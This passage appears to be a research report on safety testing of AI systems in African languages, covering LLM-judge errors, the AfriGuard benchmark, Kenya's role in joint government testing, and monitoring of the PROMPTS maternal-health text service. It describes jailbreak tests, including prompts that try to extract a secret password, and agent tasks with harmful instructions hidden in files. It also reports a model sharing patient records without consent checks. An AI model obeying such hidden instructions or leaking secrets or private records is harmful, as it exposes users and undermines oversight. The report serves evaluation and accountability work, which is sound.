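Suppose a chatbot gives safe answers 90% of the time in both English and Amharic. A judge that is right 95% of the time in English would rate 86% of the English answers as safe. If the same judge is right only 60% of the time in Amharic, it would rate 58% of the Amharic answers as safe. The chatbot would then appear 28 percentage points less safe in Amharic, even though it is equally safe in both languages.

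Judges can also be biased, and the direction is hard to predict. *Challenges and Recommendations* warns that they often overrate answers in low-resource languages. But in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave lower grades on most measures than native speakers of ten African languages did. In the Hausa study, a fine-tuned model described *dahu* as an organisation that looks after animals. Gemini rated this answer helpful and high-quality, apparently because the Hausa was fluent.

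The language of the instructions can also affect how models grade texts. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro had four open models grade texts in 27 languages, 20 of them African, on a scale from 1 to 5. About two-thirds of the texts were human-written reference answers, which a good model should have rated highly in every language. The rest were machine translations of varying quality. Writing the instructions in the language of the text instead of English raised one model's average score by 0.83 points and lowered another's by 0.32. In Yoruba, the same change lowered scores by as much as 2.16 points. The texts were translations, summaries and answers to ordinary questions, so the results may not apply to safety judgments.

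LLM judges can still be useful despite these errors, which probably do not explain a gap as large as Llama's in *AfriGuard* but could explain gaps of a few points, including Luna's. To check, native speakers would need to grade a random sample of answers in each language, but researchers often skip that step. *Challenges and Recommendations* reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work and found that they covered only three sub-Saharan African languages: Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. Two of the papers used LLM judges to grade answers in Yoruba without any human check.

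### What AI-written scenarios leave out

Using Grok 3 to write the scenarios made *AfriGuard* affordable and spared people from inventing thousands of harmful requests. But native speakers could only accept or reject what Grok 3 had written. A new scam spreading through voice messages in Dakar, for example, would be missing if Grok 3's training data did not include it, and the approval ratings would not show the omission.

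The prompts may also be easier than real ones. The researchers told Grok 3 to make the harmless prompts benign and the harmful ones "highly dangerous or illegal", which leaves few borderline cases. In four languages, all three annotators agreed on whether every prompt was safe. Real conversations are less clear, since someone who asks how much of a traditional remedy to give a child may be in danger without meaning any harm. A high score on *AfriGuard* therefore shows that a chatbot can handle obvious misuse in a language, but not that its advice in that language is safe.

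Because Grok 3 wrote the prompts in English and software translated them, they probably sound more formal than the way people write to a chatbot. They are unlikely to contain much Sheng or the mixture of languages common in Kenyan and Nigerian messages.

Researchers must also decide which harms belong in a test. Lemofouet and colleagues left out privacy violations and copyright because they considered these less relevant in Hausa-speaking communities, while *AfriGuard* has a category for each. Both teams include Hausa researchers, so local expertise does not guarantee agreement about what counts as a harm.

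### A small guard model for African languages

*AfriGuard* also provides data for building better tools. It fine-tuned AfroXLMR, a model that already covered African languages, to recognise harmful prompts. The training data combined the prompts in ten languages with a larger English set about 40 African countries. The guard model has 270 million parameters and is competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, a Google guard model about 33 times its size.

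At two bytes per parameter, the small model needs about 0.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 18 for ShieldGemma, so the small model could run on an ordinary laptop. This matters to the researchers in Kenya and Tanzania who told Shahid and colleagues that they could not buy specialised chips.

ShieldGemma scored only 53.1% on the African-language prompts, so matching it is a low standard. The researchers' second tool, which detects whether a chatbot has refused a request, is stronger evidence that local data helps. Its F1 was above 90% in both English and African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70%. The new tool may do better partly because it can process longer answers.

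Both tools were trained and tested on text written by Grok 3. The test used new scenarios, but the tools may still have learned to recognise Grok 3's style. Testing them on the conversations in *UbuntuGuard*, or on real messages from consenting users, would show how well they work on other text.

African researchers can now find a safety failure in an open model, confirm it with native speakers and correct it by retraining the model or adding a guard model. They have less power over commercial chatbots. A company in Lagos that builds an app on GPT-5.6 Luna can add the small guard model to its app. But if ChatGPT itself gives a dangerous answer in Wolof, researchers can only report the problem and hope that OpenAI fixes it.

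## Kenya's part in joint government testing of AI models

Governments have begun testing AI models in Kiswahili. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Kenya, represented by its special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, joined as the only African member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

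The network has published three joint testing exercises. In the first, a 2024 pilot, the American institute tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of an African role in that analysis. Kenya took part in the other two, in February and July 2025.

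### Testing two models in ten languages

The February exercise covered Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' answers in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations.

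The English set had 699 prompts in five categories:

- **Jailbreaking (251 prompts):** attempts to make the model ignore its instructions, for example by revealing a password it is supposed to keep secret.
- **Privacy (148):** requests for private or sensitive information.
- **Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime (100 each):** requests for help with offences such as plagiarism, murder or money laundering, mixed with some harmless questions.

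The prompts came from existing English and Japanese test sets, so some made little sense in an East African setting. In one, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a man at a Japanese address.

An answer counted as acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone cause harm. An LLM judge labelled every answer, then native speakers labelled the answers, and the native speakers' label counted if the two disagreed. Across the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%.

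### What the Kenyan team found in Kiswahili

The two models differed more in Kiswahili than these averages suggest. The gap between them was large in most categories and reached 31 percentage points in one. At least one model gave acceptable Kiswahili answers to the jailbreaking prompts only about half the time. Results were similarly poor in Japanese and Korean, so this weakness was not limited to languages with little data.

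The Kenyan team also described the kinds of errors it saw. Some answers included a warning that the request was illegal but still gave some of the steps. One answer contained both a refusal to reveal a secret word and the word itself. Others switched to English, repeated the prompt or responded to a different question. The team did not count these errors, so it is unclear how common each one was.

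The judge and the annotators disagreed on no more than 5% of the Kiswahili answers, compared with 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Many of the disagreements the Kenyan team described were about refusals. The judge labelled far more answers as refusals than the annotators did, yet it missed an obvious one that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). It also marked some safe answers as unacceptable, including an unhelpful one that responded to a question about a hacked online tax account by explaining how to view the account's transactions.

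The low disagreement rate may make the judge look better than it was. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see the judge's labels while they worked, which may have influenced their own. Most languages also had few annotators, and the published results come from a single run of each model.

A more serious problem is that Vij and colleagues call the models A and B without revealing which is which. A Kenyan company choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 therefore can't tell from the results which one is much safer in Kiswahili. *AfriGuard*, by contrast, published its scores under the models' names.

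### AI agents in Kiswahili

The July exercise tested AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools to read files, send emails or transfer money. An agent can therefore carry out a fraud that a chatbot could only explain. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 156 tasks in each of nine languages to two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open one. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and all the tools were simulated.

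An agent passed a task if it refused a harmful request, completed a harmless one without causing harm, or asked for missing information. In Kiswahili, the larger model passed 50.6% of the tasks and the smaller one 19.9%. The table compares these results with the English ones, using figures from the Japanese team's part of the report.

| Type of task | Number | Larger model, Kiswahili | Larger model, English | Smaller model, Kiswahili | Smaller model, English |
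|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 33% | 49% | 13% | 33% |
| Harmless request, with a harmful instruction hidden in a file or web page | 38 | 79% | 66% | 32% | 8% |
| Harmless request that is easy to handle unsafely | 25 | 72% | 68% | 28% | 28% |
| All tasks | 156 | 51% | 56% | 20% | 26% |

When the user openly asked for something harmful, both models refused far less often in Kiswahili than in English. The overall difference between the languages was much smaller, at five or six points, partly because both models did better in Kiswahili on hidden instructions.

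That second result probably doesn't show better safety. As in the Hausa study, a model can appear safe simply because it does not understand the text. Of the 13 fraud tasks of this kind, the larger model passed all in Kiswahili but only four in English, while the smaller one passed none in Kiswahili. With so few tasks, translation errors, faulty tools or differences between annotators could also produce such extreme results.

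The pass rate measures competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task. The Kenyan team found that many tasks on sensitive information failed for technical reasons, such as missing files. But some failures were clearly about safety. The larger model shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed.

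LLM judges were much less reliable here than in the first exercise. Two judges disagreed with the Kenyan annotators on about 38% and 42% of the tasks, among the highest rates for any language. The developer of the worse judge says that it supports only English. Both did slightly worse than a judge that failed every answer would have done. Such a judge would have disagreed with the annotators only on the Kiswahili tasks that the agents passed, which were about 35% of the total.

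Agents' actions are harder to grade than a chatbot's answers, which probably explains much of the increase in disagreement. But the organisers had also started keeping the judges' labels separate from the annotators' main worksheet. If seeing the labels influenced annotators in February, the true disagreement in Kiswahili was already higher than 5% that month.

### Who ran the tests

Singapore's institute did most of the technical work in both exercises. The table leaves out the cybersecurity tests, which the United Kingdom led.

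| Work | February 2025, chatbots | July 2025, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the tests | Singapore and Japan | Singapore |
| Running the models | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran their own tests | Singapore; France and Korea also ran variations |
| Writing the annotation guide | Singapore | Singapore |
| Contributing new tasks | None; the institutes used existing test sets | Kenya and France |
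| Work on Kiswahili | Kenya annotated and analysed the answers | Kenya translated the tasks, then annotated and analysed the results |

Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In July its team wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools the agents needed. It also helped analyse the records of the cybersecurity tests. However, Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise.

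### How Adan and colleagues define independence

Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in an evaluation is different from having control over it. They assess evaluation projects on four criteria:

- **Power:** who designs the evaluation, and who controls the computers, data, money and model access it requires.
- **Access:** whether the evaluators run the models themselves, on what terms and for how long.
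- **Adequacy:** whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the places where people will use the system.
- **Independence:** whether the evaluators can choose what to test, repeat the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone's permission.

They used public documents to apply these criteria to 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025, then sorted the projects into three groups by who held power.

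| Group | Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, or Africans in part | Outsiders | 4, including both exercises with Kenya | None or minimal, where rated |
| Dependent innovation | Africans | Outsiders, or the project had none | 5 | Partial, or limited to critique and analysis |
| Constrained independence | Africans | Africans, at least in part | 3 | Partial or high |

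Only two projects received a "high" rating, and neither was expensive by the standards of AI research. In one, Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, tested speech recognition with about 20 hours of computing time bought with a grant. In the other, South African universities studied sentiment in more than 115,000 tweets, using their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteer annotators.

One of the "extractive" projects also shows that a lack of hardware is not always the obstacle. Hospitals in five African countries supplied images to a Spanish study of fetal ultrasound scans. The Spanish team did all the analysis on one ordinary graphics card, and the African co-authors received credit only for collecting images.

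Adan and colleagues rated Kenya's independence in the February exercise as "none", the lowest rating. Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or run the tests, and they found no documented right for it to repeat them. They rated its independence in the July exercise as "minimal", because it contributed tasks but could not run them or continue the evaluation on its own. They stress that a missing record does not prove that Kenya lacked these powers, since the reports may describe the lead institutes' work more fully.

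The main finding is that no project rated above "partial" unless its African team controlled both the design and the resources. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The ratings also depend on how they classify funding. They treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource because the funder cannot withdraw it at will, but treat free computing credits from a company as only partly the evaluator's. This is reasonable for a single project, but a team may have to stop when its grant ends, just as a team without credits would.

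Canada translated and annotated Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analysis for both languages. As with Kenya, there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. Canada is a rich country with many AI researchers, so the lack of model runs does not by itself show that Kenya lacked money or expertise. Both countries may have agreed to specialise in languages. But in July, four institutes outside the lead group contributed substantially to the design, and Kenya's was the only one of the four that did not also run models.

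### The case for joint testing

Joint testing gave Kenya results that it could not easily have produced alone. Because every institute used the same prompts and annotation guide, the Kenyan team could compare Kiswahili with nine other languages, and it found that models were similarly vulnerable to jailbreaking in Kiswahili and Japanese. Kenya would have had more independence if it had chosen its own models and measures, but this comparison would have been impossible.

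Kenya's staff also seem to have learned from the exercises. They went from labelling answers in February to writing tasks and tools in July, although they may have had those skills already. Both published reports list four Kenyans as authors and include a Kiswahili section under the Kenyan institute's name. In these sections, the Kenyan team criticised the models and the judges quite freely.

Access is where the "none" rating seems too harsh. The models in the February exercise are open, and Singapore put the test prompts on a public website along with the software for running them. Kenya therefore needed little further help from Singapore to repeat the test. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 2 27B takes up 54 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip of the kind that cloud companies rent out. If each answer took 30 seconds, one run of the full set would take

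699 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 5.8 hours

Annotating the answers would take far longer than producing them, and Kenya already had annotators. The July exercise would be harder to repeat, because the larger model was closed and its developer could change it or withdraw access.

The rating is still right about the exercise itself. Kenya did not choose what to test, and it did not publish separately. It could detect failures in Kiswahili and help confirm them, but it had no evident way to get them corrected. Vij and colleagues offer their findings to developers as lessons, and nothing in the exercise obliged Mistral or Google to act on them. Because the results do not identify the models, journalists and customers could not pressure the developer of the weaker one. Naming the models in the results would probably have done more for Kiswahili speakers than letting Kenya run the models.

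Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant receive direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise, including its measures and scoring. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to continue using the data and tools they helped create. These changes would keep most of the benefits of a common test. Kenya could, for example, lead a set of fraud tasks that every other institute then translates.

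### Kenya's own staff, money and legal powers

The makeup of Kenya's institute is hard to establish. According to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Kenya entered the network through the office of the special envoy, which sits within the Office of the President and the foreign affairs department. Adan and colleagues describe the institute as having a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own. Its staff numbers do not appear to be public. The best indication of its size is the four authors credited in the joint reports, though some staff may not have been named as authors.

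The government's 2026 draft AI policy describes the Kenya AI Safety Institute more as a plan than as an existing body. According to Techpoint Africa, the draft says that the institute "will serve" as an independent technical centre for testing models, trying to make them fail and tracking incidents. Possibly a small team already exists and the policy would give it a formal role. The draft also proposes independent audits of high-risk systems and a public register of AI systems that government bodies use.

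In June 2026 Kenya's cabinet created a standing committee on AI. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* says the committee's job is to coordinate policy between ministries, and mentions no role in testing models.

The Artificial Intelligence Bill, which Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored in 2026, would have given Kenya much stronger powers by creating an AI commissioner who could register and audit AI systems, investigate complaints and enforce the rules. The president would have nominated the commissioner from three candidates selected by the Public Service Commission, subject to parliament's approval, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026). Maximum fines would have been 5 million shillings or a percentage of a company's annual turnover.

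Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported in October that the Senate's technology committee had rejected the Bill. The committee feared that heavy fines, prison terms and strict duties would drive out local developers, many of them small start-ups that adapt open models. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that a committee had advised the Senate to wait for a national policy before legislating. That policy would not have the force of law even after the government adopted it.

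Kenya has no dedicated AI law. It relies on the Data Protection Act of 2019, which covers some automated decisions about people but was not written for testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili. No Kenyan law appears to let the institute demand access to a closed model or order a developer to fix one. For now, the institute can test open models, pay for ordinary access to commercial ones or ask companies to cooperate.

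Funding is also uncertain. The government estimated that its national AI strategy would cost about 152 billion shillings over five years, but the 2026/27 budget sets aside no money specifically for it, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026). The International Science Council (2026) found that most money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. A modest testing programme would cost a tiny fraction of the strategy's total, and paying the annual salaries of ten native speakers and a few engineers would matter more than buying expensive chips.

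No other African state has joined the network. Opoku counts 16 African countries that had launched national AI strategies by July 2025, but a strategy does not provide the staff to test a model. Kiswahili was the only African language in either of the 2025 exercises. A country may not need to join for its languages to be tested, since the network tested Hindi and Telugu without India as a member. An existing member could recruit Hausa or Amharic speakers in the same way, but the speakers' own governments would then have no formal say in what the network tests or publishes.

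## A maternal health assistant in Kiswahili

Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Nairobi, uses its own clinical staff to monitor an AI system. Its service, PROMPTS, sends pregnant women and new mothers free advice by text message and answers their questions. *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) reports that PROMPTS had reached that many mothers in four African countries by November 2026. PROMPTS may be a counterexample to the claim that oversight is weaker where expertise is scarce, because a small organisation with local nurses may monitor its software more closely than Meta monitors Facebook.

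Jacaranda intended PROMPTS only to send messages, but mothers replied to them. The service now receives about 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). About 6,000 women in Kenya die each year from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth, and delays in seeking care may contribute to almost a third of these deaths. PROMPTS is mainly meant to shorten those delays.

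### From a text message to a nurse

Women usually enrol at a public clinic or hospital. They can then text a question in English, Kiswahili or Sheng from any basic phone:

1. Software estimates what the message is about and how urgent it is.
2. It flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent. These skip the language model and go to a special queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and call her.
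3. The language model answers routine questions automatically.
4. The service asks, "Have we answered your question?" If the woman is not satisfied, a person takes over.

A staff member interviewed for *Technology in support of maternity* (Alramamneh, 2025) said the most common alerts were for bleeding, reduced fetal movement, fever and jaundice in infants. Jacaranda's co-director, Sathy Rajasekharan, said in Fast Forward's *Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal Healthcare With AI* (2025) that about 5% of messages are urgent and that a person responds to these within five minutes.

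People now check fewer answers before the service sends them. In 2022 the software chose from replies that clinicians had approved in advance. Allen's *Supporting Mothers through Digital Health* describes a more cautious arrangement in 2024, when a language model had begun writing the answers. By 2026 the model answered common questions by itself, according to Jacaranda's own description in MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*.

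| Year | Who or what wrote routine replies | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Clinicians, in advance | Any case in which the mother did not answer "Yes" to the follow-up question |
| 2024 | A language model | Each answer before it went out |
| 2026 | A language model | Urgent messages, unanswered questions and a share of answers afterwards |

Rajasekharan told Fast Forward that Jacaranda automated more replies once it was confident that the model did at least as well as a person. Jacaranda does not appear to have published the comparison.

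Eighteen nurses answer questions and audit replies around the clock. If each works 40 hours a week, about four are on duty at any time:

18 × 40 / 168 ≈ 4.3

Seven per cent of 15,000 questions a day is 1,050, or about 44 an hour, so each nurse on duty would receive an urgent message roughly every six minutes. Nurses could manage this if many calls are short or several messages come from the same woman, but it would leave little time for auditing.

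### Tests of the triage software

The most detailed published test is from 2023, before Jacaranda used a language model to write answers. *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, presents TRIM-AI, software that sorts messages into 58 subjects, such as bleeding or back pain. Six of the eight authors worked at Pennsylvania State University and two at Jacaranda.

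Jacaranda's previous software translated every message into English before classifying it. The researchers instead built TRIM-AI from a multilingual model, which they trained further on about 940,000 unlabelled messages sent to PROMPTS, many of them mixing Kiswahili and English. They then fine-tuned it on messages that helpdesk staff had labelled by subject.

TRIM-AI gives each possible subject a probability, and experts had given each subject a risk score. The urgency of a message is the average of these scores, weighted by probability:

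urgency = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p₅₈s₅₈

Suppose bleeding has a score of 10 and nutrition a score of 1. If the software gives a message a 30% chance of being about bleeding and a 70% chance of being about nutrition, the message's urgency is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. The message moves up the queue even though it is more likely to be about nutrition.

The staff had labelled 107,714 messages, and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing. TRIM-AI had an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the older system. It chose the wrong subject for more than one message in five, although some of these errors, such as confusing two urgent subjects, may do no harm. Its precision for messages about bleeding was 78%, up from 60%, but Zhang and colleagues did not report recall for these messages in the main paper.

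In a two-week field test, the researchers also randomly assigned 5,323 messages to TRIM-AI or the older system. When the assigned system was more than 75% confident of a message's subject, it sent the approved reply and asked the mother whether this answered her question. The main measure was how many said "Yes".

The paper's headline result that TRIM-AI was about 17% more accurate at predicting high-risk conditions should be treated with caution. The figure matches the average improvement on five subjects that the researchers selected because TRIM-AI had its biggest lead on them. They included jaundice in babies, but also family planning and ultrasound scans, which are not high-risk conditions. Each system also had an average of only about 46 messages for each of the 58 subjects, so chance could easily have produced some large differences.

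A mother's "Yes" is also weak evidence that a medical answer is right. Alramamneh describes a woman seven months pregnant who had been bleeding heavily for three days and told a Jacaranda worker she thought this was normal. If the software had sent her a reassuring reply about something else, she might well have answered "Yes", which would have closed her case.

### What outsiders can learn about the language model

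Jacaranda released a Kiswahili language model, UlizaLlama, in 2023. Jacaranda built it by training Meta's Llama 2 on about 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili text and then on questions and answers in Kiswahili and English. Anyone can download UlizaLlama for non-commercial use.

Jacaranda Health's *Model Card for UlizaLlama* has sample answers but no test scores. The answer about the causes of headaches is sensible and includes advice to see a professional if the pain persists. The answer about the ten best places to visit in Kenya includes Mount Kilimanjaro, which is in Tanzania, and ends with "Coffee Coffee Coffee Farms". Jacaranda Health tells developers to do their own safety testing before using the model.

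Testing UlizaLlama would reveal little about the answers mothers receive now. *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* describes a later model, UlizaMama, which was based on Llama 3 and answered over 12,000 questions a day. By 2026 Jacaranda had moved to a system based on Google's Gemma.

The best-known error rate for the service is also hard to interpret. Alramamneh reported Jacaranda's estimate that the program made errors in 30% of cases. At about the same time, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, reported that the model could respond to 70% of questions. Both figures may describe the same thing, with the other 30% being questions that the model passed to a person. Jacaranda would need to report handovers and wrong answers separately, because handing over a difficult question is good practice, while a wrong answer about bleeding could kill someone.

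None of these figures is broken down by language, either. According to a paper for the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the data for Jacaranda's system include Kenyan languages other than Kiswahili and Sheng. A mother who writes partly in one of these other languages may get worse answers than the average suggests.

### Monitoring after release

Jacaranda tracks a "Health Score" made up of five measures: how long enrolment takes, how many women consent, how many messages arrive, how many questions the helpdesk resolves and how quickly data move between systems. Williams describes two problems that this kind of monitoring uncovered.

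In Ghana, response times rose from under two seconds to 45 seconds over a month, although ordinary monitoring showed nothing was offline. About 5% of the 27,000 women enrolled there had no recorded pregnancy status, and the system kept trying to process their records until engineers fixed the fault.

The second problem appeared in 2024, when a few mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. Many were resending the same question because the helpdesk was slow to answer. Jacaranda retrained the model to cover more subjects, and response times fell. But people then wrote fewer of the answers, so it became more important to check the ones the model wrote.

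The Health Score would not detect a fast, wrong answer. To catch those, Jacaranda relies on nurses who audit replies and on an automated auditor that checks the model's answers while the service is running. Jacaranda has not said publicly how many answers the nurses read or how often they find a dangerous one. If the automated auditor is itself a language model, it may share the weaknesses of other LLM judges in Kiswahili.

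Local staff can recognise errors that such software might miss. Rajasekharan told Fast Forward that when a pregnant Kenyan woman writes "my baby is not playing", she means the fetus has stopped moving. A model without local training often treats this as a question about a newborn's development. The reply could be fluent and medically accurate but useless in an emergency.

The hardest errors to find are urgent messages that the software treats as routine. If all 1,050 messages it flags each day are urgent, it would miss about 55 urgent messages a day at 95% recall and about 260 at 80%. These recall figures are hypothetical, because Jacaranda has published none for urgent messages. Nurses could estimate the actual recall by reading a random sample of unflagged messages, plus extra messages that the software ranked just below the threshold.

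AI4D, a research programme on AI for development, says the service routes 90% of high-risk cases to hospital care, but does not explain how this was measured. If the figure covers only cases the software or staff recognised, it has the same flaw as a platform's proactive removal rate.

### Who can inspect the service

Outside researchers have studied PROMPTS, mostly as partners. Microsoft Research and Strathmore University in Nairobi worked with Jacaranda on sorting messages. The strongest study of the service's effects is *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by researchers from Harvard, the World Bank, Jacaranda and the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. They registered their main measures in advance, which made it harder to report only the favourable results.

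The trial followed 6,139 women from 40 health facilities in 2021 and 2022. Half the facilities offered PROMPTS. Women from those facilities knew more about pregnancy, prepared better for birth and sought more routine care, but the differences were small (0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations). The trial found no significant effect on seeking care for danger signs, though it could not rule out a small benefit.

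That result matters because getting women to hospital in an emergency is the service's most important safety function. But the women reported their own behaviour, and the trial did not grade the answers they received. It also took place before PROMPTS used a language model, when software sent approved replies to about 86% of messages. The evidence that PROMPTS helps women therefore comes from an earlier version, whose answers were safer but less flexible.

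No public account of the service describes a regulator inspecting its answers. Jacaranda works closely with county governments and sends hospitals feedback from mothers. This helps the authorities monitor hospitals, but they seem to do less to monitor Jacaranda itself. Kenya's AI safety institute could download UlizaLlama but would need Jacaranda's cooperation to examine the current system and its audit records.

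An organisation need not be as large as Google to publish better tests. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, asked licensed physicians to grade answers from its maternal health chatbot without telling them which model had written each one. HelpMum staff co-wrote the paper on this evaluation, *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), so it was not independent, but other researchers can request the questions and answers. Outsiders with access to PROMPTS could also test it with a method like that of *SIM-UT* (2026), in which software simulates patients, including a Kenyan woman who mixes Kiswahili and English, and another model grades the conversation.

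Jacaranda has joined an effort to improve such tests. Endless Health and The Agency Fund are working with it and nine other organisations on health benchmarks, and plan to document their methods and known biases.

### Jacaranda compared with a global platform

Jacaranda has 18 nurses for 15,000 daily questions, or 1,200 per million, whereas X had 27 moderators per million English posts. The comparison is rough, because most posts need no attention and answering a medical question takes longer than reviewing a post. Still, Jacaranda hired its nurses in the same country where Meta's contractors recruited moderators, so a lack of Kiswahili speakers cannot explain why platforms have so few Kiswahili moderators.

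The staff can also get errors corrected more easily. Facebook's moderators in Nairobi depended on specialists in Ireland, whereas Jacaranda's helpdesk and technology director are both in Nairobi. Jacaranda can also retrain its model because it builds on open-weight models.

PROMPTS has an easier task in some ways, because it covers one subject and nobody is trying to evade its software. Its weakness is that Jacaranda, which detects and corrects the errors, also decides whether anyone else hears about them. Jacaranda therefore seems to be a good counterexample for monitoring by a deployer, but not by outsiders.

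### Cost and expansion

The service costs about $2.50 per mother over the whole time she uses it, according to a staff estimate that Williams reports. With around 700,000 users a year, that would be about $1.75 million a year. The cost is low mainly because software answers most questions. If nurses had to approve every answer, as they did in 2024, the four or so on duty would each have to read about 145 an hour.

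A service in a new language needs a minimum number of staff, however few women speak the language. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours a week. In March 2026 Jacaranda and the Nigerian health organisation eHealth Africa (2026) launched PROMPTS in Hausa and English for 25,000 mothers in Kano State. If those mothers ask questions as often as Kenyan users do, they will send about 540 a day, including about 38 urgent ones. Five staff would be enough, but each would serve 5,000 mothers, compared with 39,000 in the main service.

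This cost per mother would fall quickly if the service grew in a language as large as Hausa, but would stay high in one with only a few thousand pregnant speakers. Jacaranda could save money by staffing smaller languages only during the day. A woman who started bleeding at night would then depend on a translation or on the model.

Jacaranda may also have less control over monitoring as it expands. The Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* says that Jacaranda still largely runs the Kenyan service, but that governments elsewhere are meant to manage the helpdesk. A nurse in Kano who noticed a recurring error would then have to report it to a separate organisation in another country.

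Some of the limits on PROMPTS come from a shortage of health services, which even perfect Somali or Kiswahili would not fix. PROMPTS had not reached Kenya's semi-arid northern counties when Alramamneh wrote about it, although women there were among those least likely to get care. In Garissa, only 31% had made at least four hospital visits during pregnancy, compared with 66% nationally. Jacaranda Health said that many people in these counties were nomadic, which made them difficult to enrol, and that the region had too few health facilities to refer them to. Jacaranda's *2 million mothers* explains that PROMPTS could identify women with postnatal depression but could not expand its counselling support without a broad network of free counsellors.

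### Who monitors general-purpose models in health care

Clinicians can also monitor AI by checking its suggestions before they reach patients. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues studied a system that 16 Kenyan primary care clinics had built into their medical records between July and September 2024. It advised clinicians, who could reject bad suggestions. A panel of trained physicians later reviewed 1,469 records. PROMPTS has no clinician checking its answers to routine questions before patients receive them, so its audits have to catch more errors.

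General-purpose models may need less local training than Jacaranda's early models did. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. They compared answers from five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2, with those of local clinicians. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English but still scored higher than the clinicians.

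This was a test, not a deployment. If Rwanda gave health workers access to GPT-4o, somebody would still have to employ Kinyarwanda-speaking clinicians to check a sample of its answers for poor ones, even though its average scores were good. Those clinicians could change the instructions or stop using the model, but they would depend on OpenAI to fix it.

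## African research centres and who funds them

Jacaranda pays its own nurses to check its software, but researchers who test other organisations' systems need outside funding. In Africa, this usually comes from a foreign foundation, a foreign government or an AI company. A handful of small groups do most of the public work on AI safety in African languages. They have produced a lot in a short time, but most grants in this field pay for language data, and very few pay for ongoing monitoring of systems already in use.

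### Masakhane and its language hub

Masakhane began in 2019 as a volunteer network of researchers who build software for African languages. It still mainly works on language tools, but it also does much of the safety testing. Its members made several of the tests described in earlier sections, including *AfriGuard*. Adan and colleagues also credit it with Uhura, which tests models' scientific knowledge and truthfulness, and AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages.

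The network's legal body, the Masakhane Research Foundation, runs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which started making grants in 2025. The hub has a five-year plan to pay for data in more than 50 languages, improve speech recognition and other models, and support applications in health, education and farming. The managers it lists handle strategy, projects, grants and finance, while the groups it funds do most of the research. It aims to reach a billion Africans by 2029, though this would be hard to verify.

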